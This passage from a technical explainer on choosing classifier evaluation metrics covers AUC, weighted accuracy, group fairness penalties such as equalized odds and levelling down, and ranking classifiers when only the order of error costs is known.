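The reply makes more sense when places are limited, such as when a hospital has a fixed number of intensive care beds or a bank has enough staff to investigate only so many payments. The number of places then decides the threshold, which can reasonably differ between models. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that AUC matches expected cost if the share of cases flagged is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Hand and Anagnostopoulos, in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure …* (2013), accept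 that AUC is coherent in this setting, but object that nobody running a screening programme thinks they are as likely to examine almost everyone as hardly anyone.

Flores and colleagues therefore recommend AUC only when places are limited and their number is unknown. When the number is known, the ranking doesn't depend on the costs. If every model flags exactly K cases, each extra positive among them removes one false negative and one false positive, so the model that finds the most positives has the lowest cost at any cost ratio. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1, computed with those K cases flagged, would all rank it first, but AUC might not. For example, D and E have identical AUCs. With 20 places, D fills them all with true positives, while E would find 12 or 13. With 80 places, E finds all 50 positives and D finds 42 or 43.

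### A test across prevalences and costs

Lombardo and colleagues compared about two dozen metrics with total cost over the full range of prevalence and cost share w. At each point on a grid of these two quantities, they created 100 samples of 200 cases and marked the required number as positive at random. For each sample they generated 201 sets of predictions, one for each possible number of flagged cases from 0 to 200, and chose which cases to flag at random. They then ranked the 201 sets by each metric and by total cost, and measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. They also used a version of the correlation that gives extra weight to the top ranks.

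The costs came from the data on phone customers and borrowers and varied from case to case. For the phone company, a false positive costs the price of a retention offer, which is the same for every customer, and a false negative costs revenue that depends on the customer's monthly bill. For the lender, the loss on a default depends on the credit line, and refusing a good borrower forfeits a profit that also varies. At each point of the grid, the team adjusted one parameter, such as the price of the retention offer, to produce the required w. The costs were often very uneven. In the lending data, the standard deviation of the false positive cost was typically more than twice its average.

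When fewer than half the cases are positive, the results depend mainly on whether w is above or below the share of negatives:

| Cost share w | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Recall and F1 | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the share of negatives | Agrees with cost | Weak agreement | Rank in reverse | Agrees with cost |
| Close to the share of negatives | Starts to fail | Agrees with cost | Switch direction | Agrees with cost |
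| Well above the share of negatives | Fails | Weak agreement | Agree with cost | Agrees with cost |

Accuracy did well when the two errors cost about the same, and also when errors on the larger class cost more. There it beat many of the metrics people use to correct for imbalance. It failed when errors on the smaller class cost enough to outweigh their rarity. When most cases are positive, this happens at values of w below the share of negatives. Balanced accuracy did well only in a narrow range, as did other scores, including Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which are also popular for imbalanced data. F1's reversal was milder than recall's when measured by the standard correlation. Weighted accuracy agreed closely with cost nearly everywhere, as did a few other scores that use the average costs. According to the paper, this was partly to be expected, since those scores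 already include most of the information that determines cost.

### What random predictions leave untested

The pattern in the table follows almost entirely from the random predictions. If 20% of cases are positive, flagging ten more at random catches two more positives on average and raises eight more false alarms. Any two sets of random predictions therefore break even when a missed positive costs about 4 times as much as a false alarm. Above that ratio, flagging everyone costs least, and below it, flagging nobody does. Accuracy ranks flagging nobody highest, which is correct below 4 and wrong above it. Recall always favours flagging more people. Balanced accuracy is about 50% for every random set, so its ranking of them is mostly noise, which matters little only when the true ratio is near 4 and the costs also differ only by chance.

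Trained classifiers are better than chance, and their break-even ratios vary from pair to pair. At 20% prevalence and a cost ratio of 3, accuracy ranks A above B even though A costs 60 and B costs 45, whereas the grid suggests that accuracy is a safe choice there. Balanced accuracy ranks all three classifiers correctly. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well accuracy ranks real models and understates how well balanced accuracy does. This problem affects the case for weighted accuracy less, because that case rests on a proof that holds for any predictions when costs are constant within each class.

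The experiment also provides little evidence about AUC or the H-measure, because random flags have no scores. Its "ROC-AUC" is the area under a curve drawn through a single point, which equals balanced accuracy. Without scores, the H-measure with its original standard weights reduces to plain accuracy.

The model-selection simulation in the same paper is also a poor test of balanced accuracy. At 1% prevalence and a cost ratio of 1/9, plain accuracy picked the candidate with the lowest misclassification cost, while balanced accuracy picked one whose cost was 3,155 units higher. But in the simulation, the share of positives found was the square of the false positive rate, so a candidate that flagged half the negatives found only a quarter of the positives. The area under this ROC curve is one third, not the two thirds given in the paper, and no candidate beat guessing. On such a curve, flagging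 nobody and flagging everybody tie for the highest balanced accuracy, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

### When a few cases carry most of the cost

Lombardo and colleagues then made the phone company's revenue far more uneven by turning between 1% and 20% of customers into very large accounts that together brought in between 20% and 99% of revenue. They repeated the grid for each combination. Weighted accuracy still tracked total cost fairly well if the large accounts brought in no more than about 40% of revenue or made up at least 5% of customers. It stopped doing so when about 2% of customers brought in most of the revenue.

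Balanced accuracy and F1 don't show which customers a classifier missed, because they are calculated from counts such as the number of false negatives. In a sample of 200, 2% is four customers, and missing one of those four can matter more than all the classifier's other errors together.

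## How do unequal fairness violations change the ranking?

The scores so far add up errors over everyone, so they don't show which groups the errors affect. A developer can account for this by computing error rates for each group and penalizing the gaps between them. With this penalty, a classifier can rank first even if it makes more errors of both kinds than its rivals, which no cost ratio could do. The ranking also depends on how serious each kind of gap is, because a gap in missed cases may do much more harm than an equal gap in false alarms.

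### Error rates within groups

A group's false negative and false positive rates are calculated from its members alone. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two fairness standards that compare these rates across groups. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if both error rates are the same in every group. It satisfies equal opportunity if the false negative rates are the same, even if the false positive rates differ. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) considers equal opportunity a meaningful guarantee when false negatives are the greater fairness concern.

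An older standard, demographic parity, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. Hardt and colleagues objected that even a perfect classifier can fail it. If 50% of one group and 10% of another are truly positive, a classifier that makes no mistakes flags those same shares. It satisfies equalized odds but has a demographic parity gap of 40 percentage points.

The next table compares three classifiers on 400 people in two groups. Each group has 100 positives and 100 negatives. (The letters D and E no longer refer to Provost and Fawcett's two models.)

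| Classifier | False negative rate, groups 1 and 2 | False positive rate, groups 1 and 2 | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10%, 30% | 10%, 10% | 60 | 85% |
| E | 22%, 22% | 12%, 12% | 68 | 83% |
| F | 20%, 20% | 0%, 20% | 60 | 85% |

E satisfies both standards, F satisfies only equal opportunity, and D satisfies neither. Across both groups combined, D and F miss 20% of positives and flag 10% of negatives, while E misses 22% and flags 12%. Weighted accuracy therefore ranks E last at every cost ratio. Its only advantage is that it treats the two groups alike.

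### A score that combines errors and gaps

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, put both concerns into one score. For two classes and two groups it is

combined score = (1 − λ) × [a₁ × false negative rate + a₂ × false positive rate] + λ × [b₁ × gap in false negative rates + b₂ × gap in false positive rates]

The score is a cost, so lower is better. It has three sets of weights:

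- The misclassification weights, a₁ and a₂, set how much each overall error rate counts. They apply to rates, not to cases, so they have to reflect prevalence as well as the cost of each error.
- The fairness violation weights, b₁ and b₂, set how much each gap between the groups counts.
- The trade-off weight, λ, sets how much the gaps count against the errors. At 0 only errors matter, and at 1 only gaps do.

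The number of weights grows quickly because every pair of groups has its own violation weights. Three classes and three groups require 25 weights in total. Hiranandani and colleagues also designed a way to recover the weights from a person's choices between classifiers.

With a weight of 1/2 on each rate and each gap, the error part of the example is simply 1 minus accuracy. D scores 0.15 × (1 − λ) + 0.10 × λ, because its gaps of 20 points and zero average 10 points. E has no gaps and scores 0.17 × (1 − λ). The two tie when

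λ = extra error ÷ (extra error + reduction in the gap) = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 1/6

Above 1/6, E ranks first. Below it, D does, tied with F, whose gaps are zero and 20 points.

D and F tie at any λ only because the two gaps have equal weights. Suppose a gap in false negative rates is four times as serious as a gap in false positive rates, so that b₁ is 0.8 and b₂ is 0.2. D's violation is then 0.16 and F's is 0.04, and the ranking depends on λ as follows:

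| Trade-off weight λ | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/9 | F, D, E |
| 1/9 to 1/3 | F, E, D |
| Above 1/3 | E, F, D |

If the weights were 0.2 and 0.8 instead, D and F would swap places in every row. Accuracy cannot separate them at all.

The value of λ means little without the scale of the other weights, so a team that borrows a λ also needs to know which scale it was set on. In the example, each set of weights adds up to 1, whereas Hiranandani and colleagues make the squares of the weights in each set add up to 1 (for more than two groups, they scale the violation weights slightly differently). On their scale, with the same four-to-one preference, E overtakes D at a λ of about 0.127 instead of 1/9.

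A similar choice arises with real classifiers. In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, Žliobaitė (2015) trained decision trees to predict who has a high income. The most accurate tree was right 85.1% of the time, but the share of men it predicted to have a high income was 17.9 percentage points higher than the share of women. Žliobaitė then changed some of the training labels to remove the gap between men and women. The tree trained on the changed data was 83.5% accurate and had a gap of 6.1 points. If the score weights the gap by λ and the error rate by 1 − λ, the second tree ranks first once λ is above about 0.12.

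Žliobaitė also warned that a gap can shrink merely because a classifier accepts fewer people. A rule that accepts nobody has no gap between groups, and at λ = 1 it would tie for first place. In the same experiment, naive Bayes had a smaller gap than logistic regression (13.5 points versus 18.3), but it also accepted fewer people (15.4% versus 20.2%). As a share of the largest gap possible at each acceptance rate, the two gaps were nearly equal, at 60% and 61%.

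### Why the two gaps can differ in seriousness

In cancer screening, a false negative leaves a cancer untreated, while a false positive usually leads to unnecessary checks or scans. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses this as its main example, with an imaginary system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. If D and F were screening systems, D would miss 20 more cancers in group 2 than in group 1, and F would send 20 more healthy people in group 2 for needless scans. The gaps are the same size, but most patients would probably consider D's much worse. False alarms can also be serious, as overdiagnosis in breast screening has led to unnecessary surgery, so the weight on the false positive gap should rarely be zero.

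In lending, the most important fairness gap may be in the error that costs the lender less. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They treated people who would repay as the positive class, the reverse of the bank example above, so a false negative means refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid. They assumed that lending to someone who defaults costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as such a refusal, so the lender's misclassification weight is much larger for false positives. But with the same score threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones, which is a gap in false negatives. A developer who copied the violation weights from the lender's costs would give this gap the smaller weight.

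Hardt and colleagues also calculated how much of the maximum possible profit the lender would keep under each standard:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Requiring equal false positive rates as well as equal false negative rates (equalized odds) raises the lost profit from 7.2% to 19.8%. The scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups, and equalized odds forces the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to a real lender, because the study counted default on any account, which is much more common than default on a new loan.

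False positives also harm some borrowers. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) describes earlier work showing that a fairness rule can lead a bank to lend to people in the disadvantaged group who are likely to default, which lowers the group's credit scores in the long run. The right weight on the false positive gap depends on how often that happens and how much harm it does.

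### When equality makes one group worse off

Compared with D, E misses 8 fewer positives in group 2 but 12 more in group 1, and it raises 2 more false alarms in each group. E's equality comes partly from serving group 1 worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down when the better-served group's loss isn't needed for the other group's gain.

Suppose the developer could treat group 1 as D does and group 2 as E does. This mixed classifier would make 54 errors, for an accuracy of 86.5%. With equal weights, the combined score ranks E above it whenever λ is more than 1/3. Raising group 1's false negative rate by one point raises the overall rate by only half a point but closes the gap by a full point, so above 1/3 the change improves the score even though it helps nobody. If the better-served group is smaller, levelling down improves the score at an even lower λ.

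Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why developers get this result without intending it. Methods that enforce equality usually try to keep as much accuracy as possible, and they lose the least by changing the decisions the model is least sure about, in both groups. The team ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap closed partly because results improved for the disadvantaged group and partly because they got worse for the advantaged one. Such a drop doesn't prove levelling down, since some of it may have been unavoidable. But the usual reports give only the size of the gap, so a reader can't see the drop.

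*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain ads. The system improved the settlement's compliance metrics, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied a Fairlearn tool that sets a separate threshold for each group to models that predict loan default. One model had flagged the lowest-income quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the highest-income quarter. The tool brought the ratio to 0.97, but it did so by flagging about 40% of every income group, while the original model had flagged under 4% of borrowers.

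The fairness rule may not have caused all of that rise. Narla's tool chose thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy, while the original model used the default threshold. About 20% of these borrowers defaulted, so balanced accuracy treats a missed default as four times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting would have increased the number of flagged borrowers even without a fairness rule.

Levelling down can sometimes be justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of American colleges that spend far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Most colleges could not afford to raise every team to that level, so equality requires some cuts. Cancer detection is different, because finding one patient's tumour doesn't use up anything that another patient needs. For such cases they propose replacing equality with a minimum rate that every group must reach, which they call levelling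 up. They report that it can help disadvantaged groups without harming others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality requirement but adding a baseline for each group to rule out levelling down. If D's results were the baseline, that rule would exclude E, because E serves group 1 worse than D does.

However, the mixed classifier may not be available, because it needs to know each person's group, and the law may forbid using that information or the data may not include it. Hardt and colleagues also see a benefit in making the decision maker bear the cost of poor predictions. A lender that loses money because its scores work badly for a minority has a reason to collect better data, which refused applicants cannot do themselves.

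### A penalty or a limit?

The combined score weighs unfairness against accuracy, so a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh any gap. At λ = 0.1 and equal weights, D ranks above E despite missing three times as many positives in one group as in the other. People who regard equal treatment as a right may reject this trade and instead set a limit on the gaps, then choose the most accurate classifier within it. Ben-Porat and colleagues model lending this way, with a regulator that sets the fairness rule and a bank that maximizes its revenue under that rule.

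For a developer who is still training a classifier, putting a weight on fairness violations and setting a limit on them are closely related. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) minimize a cost that includes a fairness term with weight λ, and show how λ corresponds to the Lagrange multipliers of a constraint. A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if the limit were slightly looser. A strict limit on fairness violations therefore implies a weight on them, even if nobody states it.

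The approaches differ more when a developer has a short list of finished classifiers. A limit of 10 points on each gap rejects D and F and leaves E. A limit of 20 points accepts all three, so the developer ranks them by accuracy, and D and F tie again. To prefer F to D, the developer has to decide that the false negative gap is worse and set a stricter limit on it than on the false positive gap.

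The size of the limit is also a value judgement. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), which minimizes weighted errors subject to limits, considers a tolerance of five percentage points. If the tolerance allows African Americans to have the higher error rate, it adds to their disadvantage. If it requires them to have the lower one, it amounts to affirmative action, which is legally contested. The combined score has the same ambiguity because it counts a gap equally whichever group is worse off.

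Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that every fairness rule assumes something about what a decision is worth to people. Demographic parity, for example, assumes that every loan benefits its recipient equally. They prove that a rule built on wrong assumptions can leave the disadvantaged group worse off than no rule at all, but that it helps whenever the same group is disadvantaged under both the assumed and the actual benefits. This condition is fairly mild, so rough estimates of the harm may be good enough for a rule that requires equal benefit. The ranking of D, E and F is more sensitive, because a modest change in the weights can reverse it.

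### When fairness measures disagree

A developer who wants to penalize fairness gaps must choose which ones, and the measures can conflict. Narla cites Chouldechova's 2017 proof that calibrated scores and equal error rates generally cannot both hold when prevalence differs between groups. Under the same condition, demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict for any classifier whose decisions carry information about the outcome.

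Narla's results show what this can do to a ranking. Three models predicted which law students would pass the bar exam:

| Model | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.543 |
| Random forest | 0.336 | 0.524 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.518 |

Logistic regression is the fairest of the three by demographic parity and the least fair by equalized odds. The differences are at most 2.5 points, so the reversal could be due to chance.

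A correction tool can also work much better for one standard than for the other. In data on school pupils, Narla's tool cut one model's equalized odds gap by 64% when it targeted equalized odds, but cut the demographic parity gap by only 9% when it targeted parity. For a model trained on health survey data, the cuts were 12% for equalized odds and 81% for parity. The school data covered only 395 pupils, and Narla ran the two corrections separately, so these figures mainly show that success on one standard is a poor guide to success on the other.

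In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure this disagreement in face recognition models that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Alsayed computed accuracy and the two error rates for four groups and combined the differences between these measures into a Fairness Disagreement Index. Half of the index comes from differences in the measures' values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and half from differences in how they rank the groups. The index is zero when the measures agree perfectly, and it was between 1.10 and 1.14 for FaceNet and between 0.99 and 1.05 for ArcFace. As the decision threshold rose, the accuracy gap between the groups fell from about 0.17 to 0.07, while the gap in false negative rates stayed low. Alsayed concludes that reporting a single fairness metric is not enough.

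That advice is sensible, but the index is weak evidence for it. The groups were not demographic groups, since Alsayed sorted people by the first letter of their names. The group results published as an example also agree almost perfectly:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
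| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

By all three measures, group A is served best and group D worst. Alsayed's formula gives about 0.02 for this table if the groups are ranked from best served to worst served on each measure. It gives about 0.91 if they are ranked from the highest number to the lowest, because high accuracy is good but high error rates are bad. The published values are much closer to 0.91, so most of the reported disagreement may come from this mismatch. The table is also inconsistent, because a group with error rates of 5% and 3% must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%, not 90%.

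The fairness measures still conflict, and the combined score resolves only part of that conflict. Developers can set the violation weights to reflect how much each error rate gap matters. But the score has no term for demographic parity or calibration, so using it means deciding that unequal errors are the kind of unfairness that counts.

### What group rates leave out

Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge that their score has the same limits as every measure based on group rates. One limit is that groups can have equal rates overall while their subgroups have different ones. Suppose a classifier misses 4% of positives among young women and older men, and 40% among older women and young men. If the four subgroups have equal numbers of positives, the false negative rate is 22% for women, men, young people and older people. A score that compares women with men, or young with old, would show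 no violation.

Adding the subgroups to the score exposes the gap, but four groups form six pairs, which need 12 violation weights instead of two. Small groups also make the rates unreliable. Narla tested the threshold tool on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. For logistic regression, the gap between the most and least often flagged groups rose from 0.545 to 0.714 after the correction. Among groups with at least 30 people in the test data, the gap fell from 0.385 to 0.187. The two results differ because the second leaves out eight of the 1,235 test cases, seven Asian defendants and one Native American.

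Group rates also miss unfairness between individuals. To reach equalized odds in the lending study, Hardt and colleagues had to set two thresholds for each race and randomly approve applicants who scored between them, so two applicants of the same race with the same score could get different answers. Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly, but someone has to define who counts as similar. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses an alternative called maxmin fairness, which requires that nobody's chance of a good outcome could improve without lowering the chance of someone no better off. This rules out levelling down, which means making a well-served person worse off for no one's benefit.

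Equal or unequal rates are little evidence of what caused them. Hardt and colleagues construct two lenders. One lowers an applicant's score because of the applicant's group. The other looks only at wealth, which determines who repays and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would call the first lender discriminatory but hesitate to say the same of the second, yet the outcomes, groups and scores follow exactly the same pattern for both. Any metric that uses only those three things, including the combined score, must therefore rate the two lenders equally. Hardt and colleagues recommend treating a gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

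## What can be concluded when only the order of the costs is known?

Weighted accuracy requires a value for the cost share w, and the combined score requires several more weights. Many teams have none of these numbers. They usually agree that a missed case is worse than a false alarm, but can't say by how much. This puts w between 1/2, where the two errors cost the same, and 1, where only misses matter. Adams and Hand (1999), in *Comparing classifiers when the misallocation costs are uncertain*, treat knowing only the order as the extreme case, in which an expert can say nothing more about the two costs.

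Knowing the order of the costs is enough to rank some pairs of classifiers. To rank the others, a developer has to guess a weight, and a guess that matches the order can still do worse than plain accuracy.

### The endpoint test

Suppose a miss costs w and a false alarm costs 1 − w. The difference in total cost between two classifiers, X and Y, is

cost of X − cost of Y = w × (FN of X − FN of Y) + (1 − w) × (FP of X − FP of Y)

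The error counts don't depend on w, so the cost of X minus the cost of Y is a straight line when plotted against w. If that line is below zero at w = 1/2 and at w = 1, it is below zero everywhere between them, so X costs less than Y at every w from 1/2 to 1.

At w = 1/2, the more accurate classifier costs less. At w = 1, only misses count, so the one with higher recall costs less. If X has both higher accuracy and higher recall than Y, it costs less whatever the exact cost ratio. If X has higher accuracy but Y has higher recall, the line crosses zero inside the interval, so each classifier costs less for some of the possible ratios. The counts and the order of the costs are then not enough to determine which classifier costs less.

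| Classifier | Accuracy (w = 1/2) | Recall (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 65% | 75% |
| C | 82% | 60% |

C has higher accuracy and recall than A, so it costs less at every cost ratio consistent with the known order, even though it raises ten false alarms and A raises none. A is more accurate than B but has lower recall, so the order alone doesn't determine which of them costs less. They break even at w = 2/3 (a cost ratio of 2). The order doesn't determine whether B or C costs less either, and those two break even at about w = 0.87 (a cost ratio of 6.7).

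Decision analysts studied the general problem long before machine learning researchers had much need for it. Kirkwood and Sarin (1985), in *Ranking with Partial Information*, derived conditions for deciding whether partial knowledge of the weights is enough to rank two options. They applied their method to materials for containing nuclear waste.

### Why the order leaves so much open

A rule that flags everyone has a recall of 100%, so no classifier that misses anybody can beat it at w = 1. Knowing only the order of the costs therefore rarely eliminates it. On the test set for A, B and C, it would raise 80 false alarms and have the lowest cost at any cost ratio above 10.

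Most people who say that a miss is worse than a false alarm would not accept a million false alarms to prevent one miss, so they know the cost ratio has some upper limit as well as knowing the order of the costs. Adams and Hand argue that someone can almost always rule out both a ratio of zero and an infinite one.

The endpoint test also works on a narrower interval. Suppose we know that a miss is worse than a false alarm, but at most five times as bad. The next table gives the total costs at the two ends of that range, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1.

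| Classifier | Cost at a ratio of 1 | Cost at a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 |
| B | 35 | 55 |
| C | 18 | 50 |
| Flag everyone | 80 | 80 |

C has the lowest cost at both ends and therefore at every ratio between them. One rough upper limit is enough to identify C as the best classifier, but not to rank A and B.

Adams and Hand ran a similar comparison on real diabetes data, with 230 people in the test set. A neural network had an AUC of 0.7793, and quadratic discriminant analysis, an older statistical method, had an AUC of 0.7781. When Adams and Hand assumed that missing a diabetic was between 4 and 10 times as serious as a false alarm, the older method had the lower misclassification cost over the whole range. They chose that range as an illustration, and the two AUCs are practically equal, so the example isn't evidence that the older method is better in general. But it does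 suggest that a fairly wide range of cost ratios can be enough to choose between two classifiers.

Prevalence also affects what can be concluded from the order of the costs. The endpoint test needs each classifier's accuracy in use, which may differ from its accuracy on the test set. If only 5% of cases in use are positive, A makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases, while C makes about 139 (20 misses and 119 false alarms). C still has the higher recall but no longer the higher accuracy, so the endpoint test can no longer rank the two. C costs less only if a miss costs more than about four false alarms. When positives are rarer, a sensitive classifier tends to raise more false alarms for each miss it prevents, so it helps less to know only that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

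### Guessing a weight in the right order

A developer who still needs a ranking can choose any w above 1/2, because all such values are consistent with the known order of the costs. But different values can give different rankings. In the example, w = 0.6 ranks the classifiers C, A, B, while w = 0.9 ranks them B, C, A.

Another method is to draw random weights that follow the known order of the costs. Hiranandani and colleagues used such weights as a baseline in their experiments, because people often know the order of the costs but not their sizes. They call the resulting score "weighted accuracy", a confusing choice because the name usually refers to a score whose weights come from actual costs. *An Improved Rank Order Centroid Method (IROC) for Criteria Weight Estimation* (Hatefi, 2023) describes a standard way to draw the weights. Random cuts divide the interval from 0 to 1 into as many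 pieces as there are weights, and the lengths of the pieces, sorted from longest to shortest, become the weights. With two weights, there is one cut, and w is the length of the longer piece.

A less arbitrary choice is the midpoint, w = 3/4, which implies that a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. Decision analysts know it as the rank-order centroid. They abbreviate this to ROC, though it has nothing to do with ROC curves. For n weights in order of importance, the weight in position i is

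weight i = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

The centroid is the average of all sets of weights that respect the order, if each set is equally likely. For two weights, it is 3/4 and 1/4. For three, it is about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

### How often the guesses are wrong

How good a guess is depends on what the true w might be. If every value between 1/2 and 1 is equally likely, the cost ratio is above 3 half of the time and above 9 a fifth of the time.

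A has a lower cost than B when w is below 2/3, which is a third of the interval. Accuracy always ranks A above B, so it is wrong with probability 2/3. The midpoint ranks B above A, so it is wrong with probability 1/3. A random weight in the right order is wrong when it and the true w fall on opposite sides of 2/3, which happens with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

For B against C, the break-even point is much higher, at 0.87, and C costs less over about 74% of the interval. Accuracy and the midpoint both rank C first and are wrong about 26% of the time. A random weight is wrong more often, about 39% of the time, because it sometimes lands above 0.87 when the true w is below it.

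| Pair | Accuracy | Random weight in the right order | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 67% wrong | 44% wrong | 33% wrong |
| B against C | 26% wrong | 39% wrong | 26% wrong |
| A against C | Never wrong | Never wrong | Never wrong |

By the same reasoning, if a share t of the interval lies below any pair's break-even point, accuracy is wrong with probability 1 − t, a random weight with probability 2t(1 − t), and the midpoint with probability t or 1 − t, whichever is smaller. A random weight is therefore wrong less often than accuracy only when the break-even ratio is below 3. If break-even points were spread evenly over the interval, accuracy would be wrong on average for 1/2 of the open pairs, random weights for 1/3 and the midpoint for 1/4.

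Knowing the order of the costs helps on average, but not for every pair of classifiers. It helps less if the developer wants the whole ranking. Accuracy ranks all three classifiers correctly 33% of the time, a random weight 34% and the midpoint 41%.

### How good is the evidence for the midpoint?

Outside machine learning, researchers have tested the centroid on decisions with several criteria, such as choosing a vehicle by price, safety and fuel use. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three formulas that turn a ranking of criteria into weights, and found the centroid the most accurate. Hatefi reviews later simulations, most of which gave the same result.

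These results depend partly on how the "true" weights are drawn. In a typical simulation, the researcher draws these weights at random, applies the formula to their order, and checks whether the resulting weights pick the same best option as the true ones. If all ordered weights are equally likely, the centroid is by definition their average, which gives it an advantage.

Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, showed how much this assumption matters. They drew true weights in two ways. In the first, all sets of weights that add up to 100% were equally likely. In the second, they drew each weight separately between 0 and 100%, then rescaled the set to add up to 100%. The table shows how often each formula chose the best option under the true weights. Rank exponent weights are another formula based on the same ranking.

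| Decision | How the true weights were drawn | Equal weights | Centroid | Rank exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 criteria, 3 options | All sets equally likely | 72.9% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| 3 criteria, 3 options | Separately, then rescaled | 78.3% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| 12 criteria, 12 options | All sets equally likely | 45.7% | 83.4% | 74.2% |
| 12 criteria, 12 options | Separately, then rescaled | 58.7% | 73.4% | 87.4% |

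Every formula that used the order beat equal weights in every scenario Danielson and Ekenberg report, so the benefit of knowing the order seems robust. The best formula depends on how the researcher assumes the decision maker thinks, and they say nobody can know how the decision maker thinks.

The hit rates probably don't carry over to classifiers. The simulated options had random values on each criterion, so some were simply better than others. Shortlisted classifiers tend to trade one error for the other, so the choice of weight matters more.

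The assumption also matters for A and B. If the two costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the smaller cost divided by the larger is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The cost ratio then exceeds 2 half of the time instead of two thirds. Since 2 is the break-even ratio of A and B, accuracy and the midpoint are each wrong half of the time, and the midpoint loses its advantage on this pair.

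*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights* avoids the problem by using a large sample of weights that real people had given. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* is its full title, and it tested eight formulas. The centroid did relatively poorly. The sum reciprocal formula came closest to the real weights, and a simple rule that makes each weight 0.716 times the one before it did as well on three of the four measures. For two weights these formulas imply quite different cost ratios:

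| Formula | w | Implied cost ratio | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (accuracy) | 0.50 | 1 | C, A, B |
| Each weight 0.716 times the last | 0.58 | 1.4 | C, A, B |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.67 | 2 | C first, A and B tied |
| Centroid | 0.75 | 3 | C, B, A |

The real weights in that sample were evidently closer to equal than the centroid weights. That is a reason for caution about the midpoint, but it doesn't show that a miss usually costs only 1.4 or 2 times as much as a false alarm. People in such studies weigh the attributes of an option rather than the harm of two mistakes, and published estimates of error costs, such as those for bankruptcy prediction, are often much more lopsided.

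Asking for more than the order of the costs may also help when the answers are imprecise. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* describes a simulation in which people's judgements of the weights contained random errors. In some conditions, weights based on ratio judgements still led to better decisions than weights based on rank order.

### Averaging over the possible weights

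A developer can also avoid picking a single w by averaging weighted accuracy over a probability distribution of plausible values, which Lombardo and colleagues call expected weighted accuracy. They show that if the distribution covers only a narrow range, this average is nearly the same as weighted accuracy at the middle of the range.

Knowing only the order of the costs leaves a wide range of possible values for w, so a classifier's expected weighted accuracy can differ from its weighted accuracy at the midpoint of that range. If every w from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, A has an expected weighted accuracy of 52%, compared with 57% at the midpoint. The expected weighted accuracy is 69% for B and 74% for C, so the ranking is C, B, A, the same as at the midpoint.

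The rankings won't always match, because weighted accuracy divides a classifier's cost by the cost of getting every case wrong. In the example, that worst cost falls from 50 at w = 1/2 to 20 at w = 1, so higher values of w have more influence on the average. The average therefore ranks classifiers as if a miss cost about 3.7 times as much as a false alarm, instead of 3 times. With 1% positives, the implied ratio would be about 7.5, even under the same assumptions about costs. Dividing the average cost by the average worst cost, as the H-measure does, removes this effect and gives exactly the midpoint ranking for classifiers with fixed decisions.

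In the experiments by Lombardo and colleagues, expected weighted accuracy had no clear advantage over weighted accuracy with average costs. But they gave the cost distribution the same mean and variance as the actual costs, so the experiments don't show how well expected weighted accuracy performs for someone who knows only the order of the costs.

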